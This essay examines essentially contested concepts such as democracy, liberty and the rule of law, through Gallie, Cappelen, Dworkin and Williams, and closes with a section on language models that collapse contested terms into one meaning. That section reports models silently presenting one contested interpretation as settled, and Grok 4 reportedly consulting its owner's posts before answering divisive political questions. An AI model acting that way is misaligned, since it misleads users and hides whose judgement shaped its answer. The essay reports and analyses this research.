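In *Essentially contested concepts*, Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006) apply Gallie's seven conditions to research on democracy and find that most of them fit. They agree that the concept is appraisive, but point out that many people in the West appraised democracy unfavourably for much of the nineteenth century. The concept is also complex. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who studied the end of dictatorships in Latin America and southern Europe, distinguished several parts of it, including civil liberties, fair elections, democratic control of workplaces and other institutions, and the extension of social benefits to citizens. Scholars who emphasise different parts often add an adjective, as in "political democracy" and "social democracy".

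Comparisons between periods illustrate openness. No European country of the late nineteenth century would count as a democracy by late-twentieth-century standards, partly because so few people could vote. Some scholars still include such countries in studies of democracy because they judge each country by the standards of its time.

Gallie's condition about exemplars fits democracy less easily. Collier and colleagues allow many exemplars instead of requiring a single original: Athens for the town meetings of New England, the American presidency for Latin America, and the British parliament for many former colonies. They also count Nicaragua's revolution of 1979 as a negative exemplar, because many South Americans feared that following it would bring back military rule. This usefully describes how countries influence one another, but it weakens the condition, because people who look to different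 models, or who want to avoid one, may not be claiming to continue the same achievement.

Collier and colleagues illustrate Gallie's condition that competition should improve the achievement with a history of scholarly co-operation. Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a system in which leaders compete for the people's votes. Robert Dahl specified the conditions for such competition in more detail, and O'Donnell later added equality before the law. Each definition built on earlier ones, and researchers came to disagree less about what the word meant. This progress is weak support for Gallie because it came from scholars settling part of the contest. It also does not answer his question of whether competition between nations over the word does more good than harm.

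### Cappelen's case against the word

Cappelen gives four kinds of reason for abandoning a word: it fails to pick out what people want to talk about, it causes verbal disputes, using it has bad effects, and better words are available. He thinks all four apply to "democracy". He stresses that this is an argument against the word and not a defence of dictatorship.

People apply the word "democracy" to Norway but not to North Korea, and to some clubs and university departments but not to the car company Tesla. Cappelen starts from the claim that a meaning that sorted groups this way would have to specify which of a group's decisions count, how many of them its members must influence and how, and what laws and customs must surround the process. In a country of 100 million people, governments, courts, firms and families make a vast number of decisions every day. Cappelen thinks nothing in our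 use of the word determines how many of these, or which ones, have to be democratic.

Cappelen compares "democracy" to "turkey", following an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. "Turkey" was once a name for the guinea fowl and later for an American bird. In between, speakers had both birds in mind, and Evans thought the word referred to neither. Cappelen suggests that "democracy" may have begun with simple decisions in small groups and lost its meaning when people extended it to whole countries. Politicians and activists then had little reason to give it a new one, because they used it mainly for the warm feelings it produces. There was also no accepted group of experts who could settle its meaning, as doctors can for "arthritis".

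The argument shows that "democracy" has no precise boundary, but neither does "tall", which still clearly applies to someone who is two metres tall. Similarly, Norway seems clearly to be a democracy and North Korea seems clearly not to be one. Cappelen replies, in effect, that a meaning must also explain what the clear cases have in common, and that people's confidence in a word is only weak evidence that it means something. But the progress that Collier and colleagues describe suggests that researchers, at least, have given "democracy" a usable meaning.

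Cappelen holds the hypothesis tentatively. His fallback is that the word has a meaning, but not one that people want. Dahl once set out conditions for democracy, including identical information for every individual, that he thought no organisation with more than a handful of people had ever met. He called the countries that came closest "polyarchies". If the word means what Dahl described, Norway is not a democracy. Thomas Christiano's definition requires only some kind of equality at an essential stage of collective decision-making. If equality in one decision is enough, North Korea may qualify. Neither meaning would let people draw the distinction they want, but Cappelen has not ruled out a meaning between these extremes.

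This is a different charge from inconsistency. A red table causes trouble for the invented word "rable" only because the word's rules are clear. If Cappelen's main hypothesis is right, "democracy" has too little meaning to be inconsistent, and List's theorem could not show that its rules conflict. Unlike Scharp, Cappelen doesn't think anything has to replace a word that people give up. An atheist who stops using "sin", for instance, doesn't need to find a substitute.

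### Describing governments without the word

However, Cappelen thinks people can say almost everything they want to about democracy in other terms. They can describe a group, the decisions it has to make, how it makes them and how people contribute. They can explain how Ashby and Barton are run, for example, without using the word. For countries, Cappelen borrows a list of more than 30 features from researchers who measure democracy, including women's right to vote, independent courts and the parties' access to the media. He objects only to adding the features up and calling the total "democracy".

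One of Cappelen's examples is a magazine article whose headline said that Hungary was killing democracy. The article accused Viktor Orbán's government of restricting the press, undermining education, weakening the courts and taking emergency powers. Cappelen thinks these criticisms are better without the headline. Weak courts would be just as objectionable even if someone proved that they were compatible with the true meaning of "democracy". Leaving out the word also forces critics to explain why independent courts matter, when they might otherwise assume that everyone agrees.

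The new vocabulary makes the facts about Ashby and Barton clearer but does not settle the argument. Carla values participation more than her neighbour does, so they can describe both towns in identical terms and still disagree about which is better governed. Cappelen would regard this as an improvement, because they would be discussing their values openly. Their continued disagreement also suggests that the word "democracy" did not cause the dispute.

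### What people say "democracy" means

The evidence that people mean different things by "democracy" comes mainly from surveys. In a Dutch survey from the 1970s that Cappelen cites, 890 people gave valid answers to an open question about democracy. About 39% associated it with liberty, such as freedom of expression or of the press, and 9.9% mentioned some form of equality. A similar question in Chile, Costa Rica and Mexico produced answers in six broad categories: liberty, equality, voting, a type of government, respect for the law, and welfare or progress. Cappelen concludes that ordinary speakers often talk past one another.

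These figures are weak evidence that people in different countries mean different things by "democracy". The Dutch survey covered only one country. The three-country survey allows a comparison, but sorting answers into six categories does not show that Chileans and Mexicans differ, since all six could be equally common in both countries. A person who answers "liberty" may also accept that democracy involves voting.

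Cappelen himself points out a more basic problem. If researchers asked people to define "kitchen", many would describe kitchens they had seen, which would not reveal the word's meaning. Similarly, someone who associates democracy with welfare may only believe that democracies look after their citizens. It would be better to ask people in several countries whether an imaginary poor country with free elections is a democracy, and whether an imaginary prosperous country with excellent hospitals but no elections is one. Consistent differences in their answers would be much stronger evidence of a difference in meaning.

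A dispute about democracy might not be merely verbal even if the two sides mean different things by the word. Cappelen contrasts Donald Trump's statement that he was trying to save American democracy with a column by the journalist Jennifer Rubin, who wrote that Republicans preferred authoritarianism. He doubts that Trump and Rubin really disagree, because they probably have different things in mind. Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word gives a different result. Cappelen says that Trump appealed to democracy as a reason for refusing to accept Joe Biden as legitimate president, and that Rubin appealed to it as a reason for resisting efforts to remove Biden. Without the word, they would still disagree about who should be president.

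### Replies from theorists

Defenders of Gallie might say that long disagreement over "democracy" is normal and no reason to abandon the word. Cappelen replies that Gallie never showed that such disputes are impossible to resolve, or that they are more than verbal. People may fail to settle an argument because it is difficult or because they lose interest. Cappelen also denies that "democracy" is appraisive. Saying that surgeons made a decision democratically during a brain operation would hardly be praise, and Plato's followers can understand the word and still think democracy is bad.

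Cappelen's point about difficulty is fair, since nobody can infer from a long dispute that it will never end. His point about praise is less damaging if Gallie's claim concerns politics, where people usually use "democracy" as praise. Cappelen also treats Gallie's first five conditions as the whole account, so he does not consider the shared exemplar. A complete criticism would have to address that condition, although the examples from Collier and colleagues suggest that it needs work in the case of democracy.

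The political philosopher Jason Brennan (2026), in *Herman Cappelen, The Concept of Democracy*, gives an example that supports part of Cappelen's complaint. He recalls a book about how to carry out a certain activity democratically. The book's answer required the author's own ideological commitments. Instead of arguing for them, the author built them into the concept of democracy, as if everyone who cared about democracy already shared them. Readers could object to this without abandoning the word, by asking for the missing argument. But a writer who could not use the word would find this harder to do. Cappelen criticises Brennan too, for calling a book *Against Democracy*. He thinks the title gets attention by provoking readers' feelings about the word, when the book's case for giving knowledgeable citizens more power does not need the word.

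Critics disagree about where abandoning the word would be most plausible. *Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025), part of a journal symposium on Cappelen's book, opposes abandoning it in political theory. Cappelen reports that the philosopher Tristram McPherson found the case for abandonment compelling for theorists but naive about politics. Theorists can define their terms at length, but a politician with two minutes to speak cannot list 30 features of a government. Cappelen admits that his substitute for one of Biden's speeches would be complicated and boring.

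### Do opponents of a regime need the word?

A stronger version of McPherson's worry is that people need the word "democracy" to resist rulers such as Orbán. On this view, the word identifies allies, as a football shirt does. People who care about free elections and a free press can use it to find one another and act together, even if none of them can define it.

Cappelen answers that people co-ordinate by sharing thoughts and plans, and that a slogan can't provide either. He also warns that anyone can exploit the emotional force of "democracy", as Trump's use of the word shows. He would not object to someone using the word to save a child's life, but he sees no reason to think that meaningless language is generally useful in politics.

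A shared label is more useful than this answer implies. People often have to find allies before they can make plans with them. One person may care most about the courts and another about the press, and a call to defend democracy can bring both to the same meeting, where they can work out what to demand. But Cappelen is right that they will then need more specific words, because agreeing to defend democracy doesn't settle whether to call for new elections, a strike or a change in the law.

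Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile as a dictator from 1973 to 1990, called his regime a "protected democracy". His opponents, including the pope, called it a dictatorship, and Pinochet protested. After he left power, some critics who thought the army still had too much influence used his phrase to say that the new system fell short of democracy. Collier and colleagues observe that Pinochet had used it for the opposite purpose, to suggest that Chile was closer to democracy than people thought.

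Cappelen could say that both sides were only exploiting the word. But by calling his regime a kind of democracy, Pinochet gave his opponents an argument that a list of his policies would not have given them. They could ask why Chileans were unable to vote him out, and he could not reply that he had never promised them anything like that. The argument works only if "democracy" has enough meaning to rule out a government without free elections. If Cappelen's main hypothesis is true, the word does not have that much meaning, and the opponents would have had to argue directly that Chileans should be able to choose their government.

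## What replacing a contested concept would lose

Pinochet's opponents could use the word "democracy" to argue against him because he had claimed it for his own regime. People who replace a contested concept may lose the ability to make arguments like this one. How much they lose depends on what they do with the old concept and its name.

Suppose Ashby's council closes the town's only private school to give children more equal chances. Lena, whose daughter went there, says the council has taken away some of her liberty. Marek, a councillor who voted for the closure, says it has not, because nobody has a right to buy their child a better start in life than other children get. If the townspeople grew tired of arguing about the word "liberty", they could respond in four ways.

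| What people do | How Ashby might do it | What they may lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a technical term for one job | Lawyers use "charter liberty" for the freedoms in the town charter | Clarity, if they confuse the new term with the old word | The ordinary word and the argument about it |
| Give the old word a new meaning | "Liberty" now covers only freedoms that people have a right to | A way for Lena to claim a loss, and for Marek to admit one, without saying that the council violated her rights | Lena's wish to choose a school, and other words for it |
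| Abandon the word | People say who may do what, and who prevents it | The connection between Lena's complaint and complaints about, say, censorship | Specific criticisms of the closure |
| Settle the contest by authority | A court makes one conception official, so that Lena's use of "liberty" counts as a mistake | A way to say that the court itself is wrong about liberty | A clear rule that people can plan around |

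Adding a technical term is the safest course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a slave whose owner never interferes with her but could do so at any time. Philosophers in the republican tradition say that the owner dominates her, and they define freedom as the absence of domination. Anyone can describe her position as "domination" without accepting that definition of freedom, so the term contributes to the debate about freedom without removing anything from it.

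Technical terms seldom threaten the contest over a concept because they seldom replace the words people already use. Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, observes that the old and new terms usually both stay in use, so theorists have to keep reminding readers which one they mean. Often dozens of theorists each propose a definition, and the experts end up as confused as everyone else. The main danger in Ashby would arise if a judge wrote "liberty" but meant "charter liberty", because readers might then think the court had found that Lena lost nothing.

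### Dworkin's conception of liberty

Giving an old word a new meaning is riskier. Ronald Dworkin proposed a new conception of liberty in response to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that liberty and equality inevitably conflict: "total liberty for the wolves is death to the lambs". Dworkin debated the proposal with the philosopher Bernard Williams at a conference in New York in 1998. *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz 2023) reconstructs their arguments from that exchange and their other writings.

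Dworkin accepted that liberty conflicts with equality if liberty means freedom from interference in doing whatever one wishes, but he saw no reason to accept that conception. Liberty has no physical structure, such as DNA, that settles what it is, so we have to ask which conception we have the best reasons to adopt. Dworkin proposed that a person's liberty is the part of their freedom that a government would do wrong to restrict. It consists of rights that everyone has equally, such as the right to free speech. On this conception, a government that promotes equality may reduce people's freedom without reducing their liberty.

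Dworkin could have denied that Ashby's council was entitled to close the school. But if the closure was rightful, his conception implies that Lena lost no liberty.

He had two reasons for wanting to avoid a conflict between liberty and equality. If they conflict, a government will sometimes wrong some of its citizens whatever it does. He also thought it good in itself for our values to fit together. He did not promise that they would, but he thought we should try to find conceptions that fit before we accept failure.

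Williams doubted that the attempt could succeed. Like Berlin, he thought that some values conflict by their nature, even within one person. Marek might care about parents' choices as well as children's chances, and he would lose something by giving up either. Dworkin replied that such conflicts may be unavoidable in personal life, but this does not show that the values guiding a government must also conflict.

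Queloz finds a more powerful objection in Williams's account of why people want a concept of liberty. Anyone with projects of their own cares whether other people obstruct them. Williams called this a concern for primitive freedom and argued that redefining a word cannot redirect it. If the council announced that "liberty" now meant "rightful freedom", Lena would still want to choose her daughter's school.

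Williams counted a frustration as a loss of liberty only if the complaint about it was consistent with accepting some legitimate political order. A would-be murderer's complaint fails this condition, because no political order could exist if people were free to kill whomever they liked. So does the complaint of someone who objects to living under any state. But most people who objected to Franco's dictatorship in Spain met the condition, because they accepted that the country needed a government and wanted a different one. The complaint also must not come merely from insincerity, ignorance or inattention. If Lena's complaint meets both conditions, he thought, other people should assume that she has lost some liberty.

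### What losers and winners need from the concept

Queloz uses Williams's account to explain what people on each side of a political decision need from the concept of liberty. Those who lose need to be able to object even to a decision they accept as rightful. Lena may agree that the council had the authority to close the school, and a good reason to do so, but still resent the restriction. On Williams's conception, she can say that the closure took away some of her liberty, and cite this loss in arguing for reopening the school or compensating parents.

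The concept does not determine how much weight her argument should have. Williams admitted that some complaints of this kind would waste everyone's time, but he thought people should decide that through politics rather than settle it in advance by definition.

Those who win need to be able to acknowledge what their opponents have lost. Using Dworkin's conception, Marek can tell Lena only that she is mistaken about liberty, although a vote against her does not show that she was wrong. Using Williams's, he can say that the closure did take away some of her liberty, but that the council thought the other children's chances mattered more. Williams considered the first reply imprudent, because people are less likely to accept defeat when told that their grievance rests on a confusion. He also thought it showed too little respect for a fellow citizen's experience.

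Marek might try to say something kinder without giving up Dworkin's conception. He could tell Lena he is sorry that she has lost some *freedom*. This seems to give her everything she needs, since Dworkin changes the meaning of "liberty" but not of "freedom".

This solution has two problems. First, people do not distinguish between the words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political philosophers normally use "liberty" and "freedom" interchangeably, and attempts to distinguish them, including Dworkin's and Williams's, have generally not caught on. French and German have only one word each, *liberté* and *Freiheit*. Second, even if everyone learned the distinction, Marek would not be admitting that Lena had lost anything of value, because Dworkin did not think that freedom was valuable in itself. Marek would be admitting only that she could no longer do something, which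 is also true of a burglar after a lock is fitted.

### How far Dworkin can answer Williams

Dworkin's proposal was partly an attempt to make political theory tidier, but it also responded to a human concern. As Queloz points out, people have good reason to want a government that never has to wrong them. Dworkin hoped to show that, on a truthful account of what we care about, nothing of value is lost whenever equality seems to defeat liberty.

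Abreu (2018), in *Conceitos de valor, interpretação, direito e política*, argues that Williams misunderstood how Dworkin chose his conceptions. Another speaker at the New York conference, Richard Wollheim, compared Dworkin's method to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw electoral boundaries to favour their own side. Dworkin replied that political philosophy has no natural boundaries to return to, unlike electoral districts, which can have compact, natural shapes. On Abreu's reading, Dworkin was looking for the conception that best fits people's convictions and practices and best shows what is valuable in them. He would therefore have had to accept a conflict between liberty and equality if the best conceptions of each led to one.

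Abreu also defends Dworkin's view of history. Williams thought that a basic concern, such as the concern for primitive freedom, has too little content to guide anyone until a society has developed it over time, so philosophers who ignore this history will misunderstand the concept. Dworkin answered that we can learn from history what people have wanted, but not when they were right. Williams himself said that restraining a murderer does not invade the murderer's liberty, and he needed a moral argument to show this. Abreu adds that learning where our convictions came from may give us reason to examine them more carefully, but only a better moral argument can show that they are wrong.

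This is a good answer to the question of which conception of liberty is correct, but it does not rebut Williams's prediction about how Lena will react when Marek tells her she has lost nothing. That prediction could be true even if Marek were right.

Williams also objected that Dworkin treats politics as though it were constitutional law. Judges interpret a single text, and if they decide a case correctly, nobody has a legitimate grievance left. Political opponents are not doing this, and they may agree about who has the authority to decide what happens without agreeing that this authority also decides what liberty is. Abreu gives the example of the Brazilian Supreme Federal Court's restriction of election donations. A citizen could agree that the constitution's commitment to equality required the restriction and still believe that it reduced her liberty.

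Abreu replies that Dworkin never let courts decide what liberty is. Dworkin thought that a court, and even a constitution, could be wrong about liberty, and that citizens could criticise them for it. Dworkin's proposal therefore gives the word "liberty" a new meaning without settling the contest by authority. Lena can still argue that she has a right to choose a school, and that the council and the courts have failed to recognise it. This reply counts against Queloz's claim that Dworkin leaves people on the losing side with no reasonable complaints about liberty.

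But under Dworkin's conception, Lena can no longer consistently make the milder complaint that the closure was rightful but took away some of her liberty. She has to accuse the council of wronging her or stop talking about liberty. If she accuses it, the new meaning will have made the argument more hostile.

Queloz considers whether Dworkin and Williams were just describing different countries. In the 1970s, Williams chaired a British committee on obscenity laws. After an American lawyer had given it his views and left, the legal scholar Brian Simpson explained to the others, "Americans believe in rights." Perhaps Dworkin's conception suits a country that relies on its Supreme Court to settle conflicts of principle, and Williams's suits one that does not.

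Queloz thinks the disagreement goes deeper, because Williams rejected Dworkin's view even as an account of American politics. Williams suspected Dworkin of dividing public life into interests, which win or lose, and principles, which are right or wrong. Under this division, if Lena's objection is not a matter of rights, Marek has to treat it as a mere interest, like a wish for lower taxes. Williams thought that people in ordinary politics also argue from principle, and that they can lose such an argument without being wrong.

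### What a definition can wear away

Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, accepts that when two values seem to conflict, looking for new conceptions of them is a sensible first step. Nobody loses anything if the new conceptions keep what people cared about, but they may not. For example, someone could remove the conflict between security and civil liberties by defining security as safety from all violence except terrorist acts that a government could prevent only by violating civil liberties. Hardly anyone who wanted security would say that this was what they wanted.

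To test Dworkin's proposal, Winter imagines an epidemic in a country where everyone has an equal right to basic healthcare. The country has just enough people with the talent to treat the disease, but they all suffer from severe seasonal affective disorder, and no amount of money will persuade them to work in winter. People who fall ill in winter therefore go without the treatment that summer patients get. The government can either leave them without the care that equality requires or force the doctors to work. Winter concludes that liberty and equality can conflict even on Dworkin's own conceptions of them.

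Dworkin could answer that the patients have a right only to the care that a government can provide without forcing anyone to work. Winter replies that this would be circular, because Dworkin already defines liberty by the rights that follow from equality and so cannot also use liberty to define equality. A defender might try to work out both sets of rights together, as we solve two equations with two unknowns. It is also doubtful that a government wrongs patients by failing to provide care that it could provide only by forcing others to work. The example shows that somebody suffers a serious loss, but it does not conclusively show that the government must wrong somebody.

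Winter's other main example is more damaging. It adapts a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain grows rich because fans gladly pay to watch him. Suppose a government bans such payments for the sake of equality, and the police jail Chamberlain for playing in black-market games. If the ban is rightful, Dworkin's conception implies that Chamberlain has lost no liberty, even though he is in jail. Winter thinks this stretches the concept too far.

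Winter calls the process value erosion. A new conception removes a conflict by leaving out some of what people valued, but they go on valuing it. Anyone who was worried about Chamberlain's freedom will be just as worried after agreeing not to call his imprisonment a loss of freedom. Dworkin would say that the freedom to do what one has no right to do was never valuable. Winter answers that people can reasonably think it was. They may value having choices, for example, or object to all use of force, even force they accept as necessary.

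Dworkin's conception is less unusual than this criticism suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke, one of the founders of liberalism, distinguished liberty from licence and denied that a hedge confines us if it only keeps us out of bogs and off precipices. Nozick, too, defined freedom in a way that depends on moral judgements. So the view that only some restrictions count as limits on liberty is already one of the traditional competing conceptions, and Dworkin could defend it without inventing a new subject.

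The comparison with Nozick also shows that such a definition settles little. People on opposite sides of the argument over taxing the rich can agree that liberty covers only what we have a right to do, and then disagree about what rights we have. Lena and Marek would do the same, so their argument would continue as one about rights. They would also lose the one position that might have brought them closer, which is that the council did the right thing even though it somewhat reduced Lena's liberty.

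### The rule of law in Florida

The rule of law is a harder case for defenders of contested concepts, because people often seem to use the phrase for whatever suits them. Waldron's example is the 2000 American presidential election, which depended on a few hundred votes in Florida. The parties fought over recounts until the Supreme Court decided the matter in December.

Almost everyone involved in the Florida recount dispute appealed to the rule of law. Katherine Harris, the state official who certified that George W. Bush had won Florida by 537 votes, called the rule of law the true victor. She had also helped lead Bush's campaign, and her critics said her part in the decision undermined the rule of law. When the Florida Supreme Court allowed a recount, judges on both sides cited the rule of law. A lawyer for Bush's opponent, Al Gore, promised that the final decision would be "based on the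 rule of law" whether or not Gore's team agreed with it. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's final decision, wrote that the real loser was the nation's confidence in judges as impartial guardians of the rule of law.

Two theorists had already complained about how loosely people used the phrase "the rule of law". Judith Shklar thought it might well have become meaningless through overuse and dismissed it as "ruling-class chatter", a verdict that points towards abandoning it. Joseph Raz objected that people used it for everything good about a political system, which made it useless, but he hoped to recover a narrower meaning.

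Waldron doubts that the phrase ever had a clear meaning to lose. Aristotle wrote in one book that laws should settle as many questions as possible in advance, and in another that laws should train and appoint officials to decide the questions they cannot settle. Antonin Scalia, who was on the Supreme Court in 2000, had earlier cited Aristotle to support giving judges as little discretion as possible. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum drew the opposite lesson, that we should trust judges of good character.

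Van der Burg reports that Waldron thinks a common problem unites such disputes. If so, the problem here is roughly how a community can be governed by laws rather than by the wishes of whoever is in charge. Strict rules limit what officials can do, but an official may enforce a deadline because it helps her party. Judges with discretion can correct for this, but they may favour one side too. Each side in Florida could point out a real danger in the other's solution. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, argues that this long tradition of dispute enriches the purposes for which people appeal to the rule of law.

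If an authority had declared that "the rule of law" meant only following written deadlines, Harris's critics could still have called her partisan, but they could not have accused her of violating the ideal she claimed to serve. They would have had to invent a new name for the danger they saw and persuade people that it mattered as much as the rule of law.

This is a good reason not to settle the meaning of "the rule of law", but the Florida recount dispute is weak evidence that arguing about it improves anyone's understanding. Most of the people Waldron quotes concluded that the rule of law required the result they already wanted. The evidence would be stronger if some of them had supported the same recount rules when those rules helped the other candidate.

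### The case for ending the contest

Williams and Waldron both emphasise what people can say because a concept is contested. The strongest evidence against them is the worst of what people have said in the name of liberty. Few people claim to be against liberty, so anyone who can attach the word to a policy gains an advantage. Berlin accused Soviet rulers of exploiting this advantage by claiming to be the true champions of freedom.

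He traced their reasoning through several steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a smoker who is driving to a tobacco shop and will probably miss a train because of it. Nobody is stopping her from doing anything, but she wishes she could control her craving. It is natural to say she would be freer if her better self were in charge. But if other people know better than she does what her better self wants, they can force her to do it and say they are setting her free. If everyone had agreed that liberty is just the absence of interference, a dictator could not have described coercion as a kind of liberty. As long as the meaning is open to dispute, a dictator can present his view as one more conception of liberty.

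A contest can also prevent agreement. Lena and Marek might both accept a plan that lets the current pupils finish before the school closes, but they may never discuss it if they spend every meeting arguing about whether she has lost any liberty. Williams's generous rule could make this worse. A factory owner who has to fit a filter to a chimney can sincerely complain about a loss of liberty, and so can a driver who has to wait at a red light. If the word "liberty" covers all these complaints, it may no longer help people who have suffered a serious loss.

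A prestigious word can also raise the stakes of a dispute. In Florida, many of the parties accused each other of destroying the rule of law when they could have alleged only that ballots were miscounted. Gallie feared that people who lost hope of converting their opponents might try to suppress them.

Finally, a replacement may let people say the same things more clearly. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom refers, at least implicitly, to an agent, something that could prevent the agent from acting, and something the agent might do or become. Without using the word "liberty", Lena and Marek can agree that the council's ban prevents her from sending her daughter to a private school, and then argue about whether equal chances for the other children justify this. Lena can still complain, and Marek can still acknowledge that he has taken something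 from her. Cappelen makes a similar case for describing governments without the word "democracy".

This is a good answer to much of what Queloz says about winners and losers, who need to be able to state and admit a loss but can do so in several vocabularies. But describing who prevents what does not explain why it matters. People who call something a loss of liberty usually imply that it needs a justification, as censorship or arrest would. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) argues that people who abandon a concept lose a whole pattern of reasoning. Without the word "liberty", Lena would have to explain why councils should need a good reason to interfere with parents, which she could previously take for granted. She could probably do so in a few sentences. The loss would be greater for someone with less time to speak or a less patient audience.

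The case against contested concepts therefore supports adding terms more strongly than it supports removing them. Lena and Marek can use MacCallum's formula to identify exactly what they disagree about and still call it a dispute about liberty. The danger Berlin described is the best reason to go further, but giving "liberty" an official meaning is doubtful protection against dictators, who often control official definitions.

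### Does contest improve a practice?

Gallie's defence depends on whether rivalry improves what the rivals value. No study seems to test this directly. Researchers would need to find out whether communities that kept arguing about a concept did better than similar ones where an authority settled its meaning. They would also need a measure of success that both sides accepted, which is hard to find when the sides disagree about what success is.

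The philosophical debate about liberty offers some indirect evidence. After Berlin warned that rulers could force people to be free, John Christman developed a conception that avoids this result. On his account, a person's freedom depends on how she came to have her desires, not on what they are. If a woman who follows strict religious rules knew of other reasonable options, could have chosen them, and weighed them rationally, she is free in this sense, and forcing her to live differently cannot make her freer.

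Republican philosophers also revised their theory under criticism. They had said that we are free only if others cannot interfere with us at will. Critics replied that nobody is free by that standard, because a group of strangers could always join forces against us. Republicans responded by asking which possible threats people can safely ignore, and critics have objected to that too.

Philosophers on both sides now understand their own positions better than they did in 1958, when Berlin published his warning. Gallie expected this kind of benefit, but it is a benefit to theories of liberty, and his claim was a much larger one about the activities that people value. The debate does not show that anyone became freer, or that the philosophers needed to compete over the word "liberty". They might have made the same discoveries using separate terms for non-interference, self-control and non-domination.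 Christianity is no easier to assess, because it is hard to say how its history would have gone if Christians had not fought over the name.

Williams's claim about people who lose political decisions would be easier to test. He and Winter both expect the losers to be angrier if the winners deny that the losers have lost anything. Queloz cites research on why democracies need losers to accept their defeats, but this research does not show that the meaning of "liberty" affects whether they do.

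Researchers could ask people to vote on a rule that restricts some of them for the sake of equality, then give three groups of losers different explanations. The first group would hear that the rule was rightful and so took away none of their liberty. The second would hear that it took away some of their liberty, but for a good reason. The third would hear the same admission without the word "liberty". If the second group accepted the result more readily than the first, that would support Williams. If the third group accepted it just as readily as the second, then losers need someone to admit their loss, which people could also do with a replacement concept.

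## AI systems that settle the meaning of contested terms

When a court makes one conception of liberty official, it has to announce its decision, and people like Lena can argue that the decision was wrong. An AI system can settle the meaning of a word much less visibly. Suppose Marek asks a chatbot whether closing the school took away anyone's liberty, and it answers no. He may never learn that this answer follows from Dworkin's conception of liberty, and that on Williams's conception the answer would have been yes.

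Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, produces only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This bypasses the discussion through which people normally choose between interpretations.

### How several meanings become one

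The definition covers ambiguous and vague words. "Harmful" is both, since it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each kind has borderline cases. The definition also covers essentially contested concepts such as justice and democracy, but not cases where context makes one meaning clearly correct, like "bank" in a question about mortgages.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace the problem to several pressures. Training tends to reward confident answers and penalise hedging. Organisations that use a model often want a single label, such as "allowed" or "banned". Chat interfaces encourage people to ask one question and accept one answer.

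Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences between a model settling an ambiguity and a person doing so. First, models are cheap to use and always available, so any tendency they have affects a huge number of questions. Second, people often treat a model's polished reply as final, when they might have argued with a friend who said the same thing. Third, when a court or a medical body fixes a meaning, identifiable people give reasons that others can criticise or appeal against, whereas a chatbot's answer usually comes with no such procedure.

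A model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues object only when the choice causes harm. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, because some passages at least allude to sex. If the model answers only yes or no, a librarian won't see why the case is difficult.

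### What people may lose

Some of the harms concern who thinks about a question and who decides it. A researcher who sorts interviews into themes learns from the interviews that don't fit, and may miss those lessons if a model does the sorting first. Power can also move from people who have to justify their interpretations to the companies that build models. Reporters found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about divisive political topics.

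Other harms affect the answer itself. A manager who asks a model to find the most "qualified" applicant might care most about productivity, leadership or getting on with colleagues. The model may rank the applicants by some other standard without mentioning it, and the manager may assume the ranking is objective. Similarly, a platform that asks a model to remove "hate speech" adopts whatever definition the model applies, which may not suit the platform's aims.

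The remaining harms build up across society. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic" and other people treat those labels as facts, one interpretation of the word can become the standard. If many models apply a word the same way, people may forget that it had other interpretations. Fixing a meaning can also break up an alliance. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people angry about debt, housing and wages, partly because it did not rank these concerns.

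These are mostly arguments about what could happen, supported by examples, but other researchers have measured parts of the problem. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Wright found that models give only a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", while Melis and colleagues and Fasching and colleagues found that different models apply different definitions of hate speech. There is much less evidence that relying on models will make whole societies less able to tolerate uncertainty. That claim rests partly on analogies, such as the finding that heavy users of satellite navigation form weaker spatial memories when they navigate without it.

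One proposed remedy is for models to list several interpretations and let the user choose. This works well for ordinary ambiguity but is not enough for contested terms. If a chatbot offers Ana and Ben several meanings of "just", Ana can choose dividing by contribution and Ben can choose dividing by need, and both may conclude that the choice is a matter of taste. But they disagree about which division is right, so a useful answer would also give each of them the best reasons for the other's view.

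### Rules that models interpret for themselves

Developers also use contested words when they train models. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles. The principles must cover many different situations, so they use broad words such as "harmful" and "biased", and the model has to work out what those words require.

To test how much Anthropic's constitutional rules leave open to interpretation, He et al. asked several independently trained models to apply them to the same scenarios. Gur-Arieh et al. report that the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. He et al. want to reduce such disagreement by making the rules more precise or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh et al. think the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, and that agreement between the models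 might be worse because it would suggest a consensus that does not exist.

The figure alone does not show which side is right. Models might disagree because a rule has several defensible readings, or because some of them misread it. Giving the same scenarios to groups of people and asking for their reasons would help distinguish these cases. If informed people divided in the same way as the models, a more precise rule would settle a real contest. If people nearly all agreed, the developer would have good reason to correct the models that didn't.

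OpenAI has used a model to check ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The model scores each answer using a detailed guide that lists signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage or dismissal of the user's viewpoint. But applying the guide requires judging which viewpoints are "legitimate" and what coverage is "appropriate", and people with different politics disagree about both.

Even a single word in an instruction can favour one side. Wang and colleagues found that models asked to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups. Some conceptions of fairness require this, but others require taking those differences into account to avoid perpetuating inequality.

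### Can a model work out what it was never taught?

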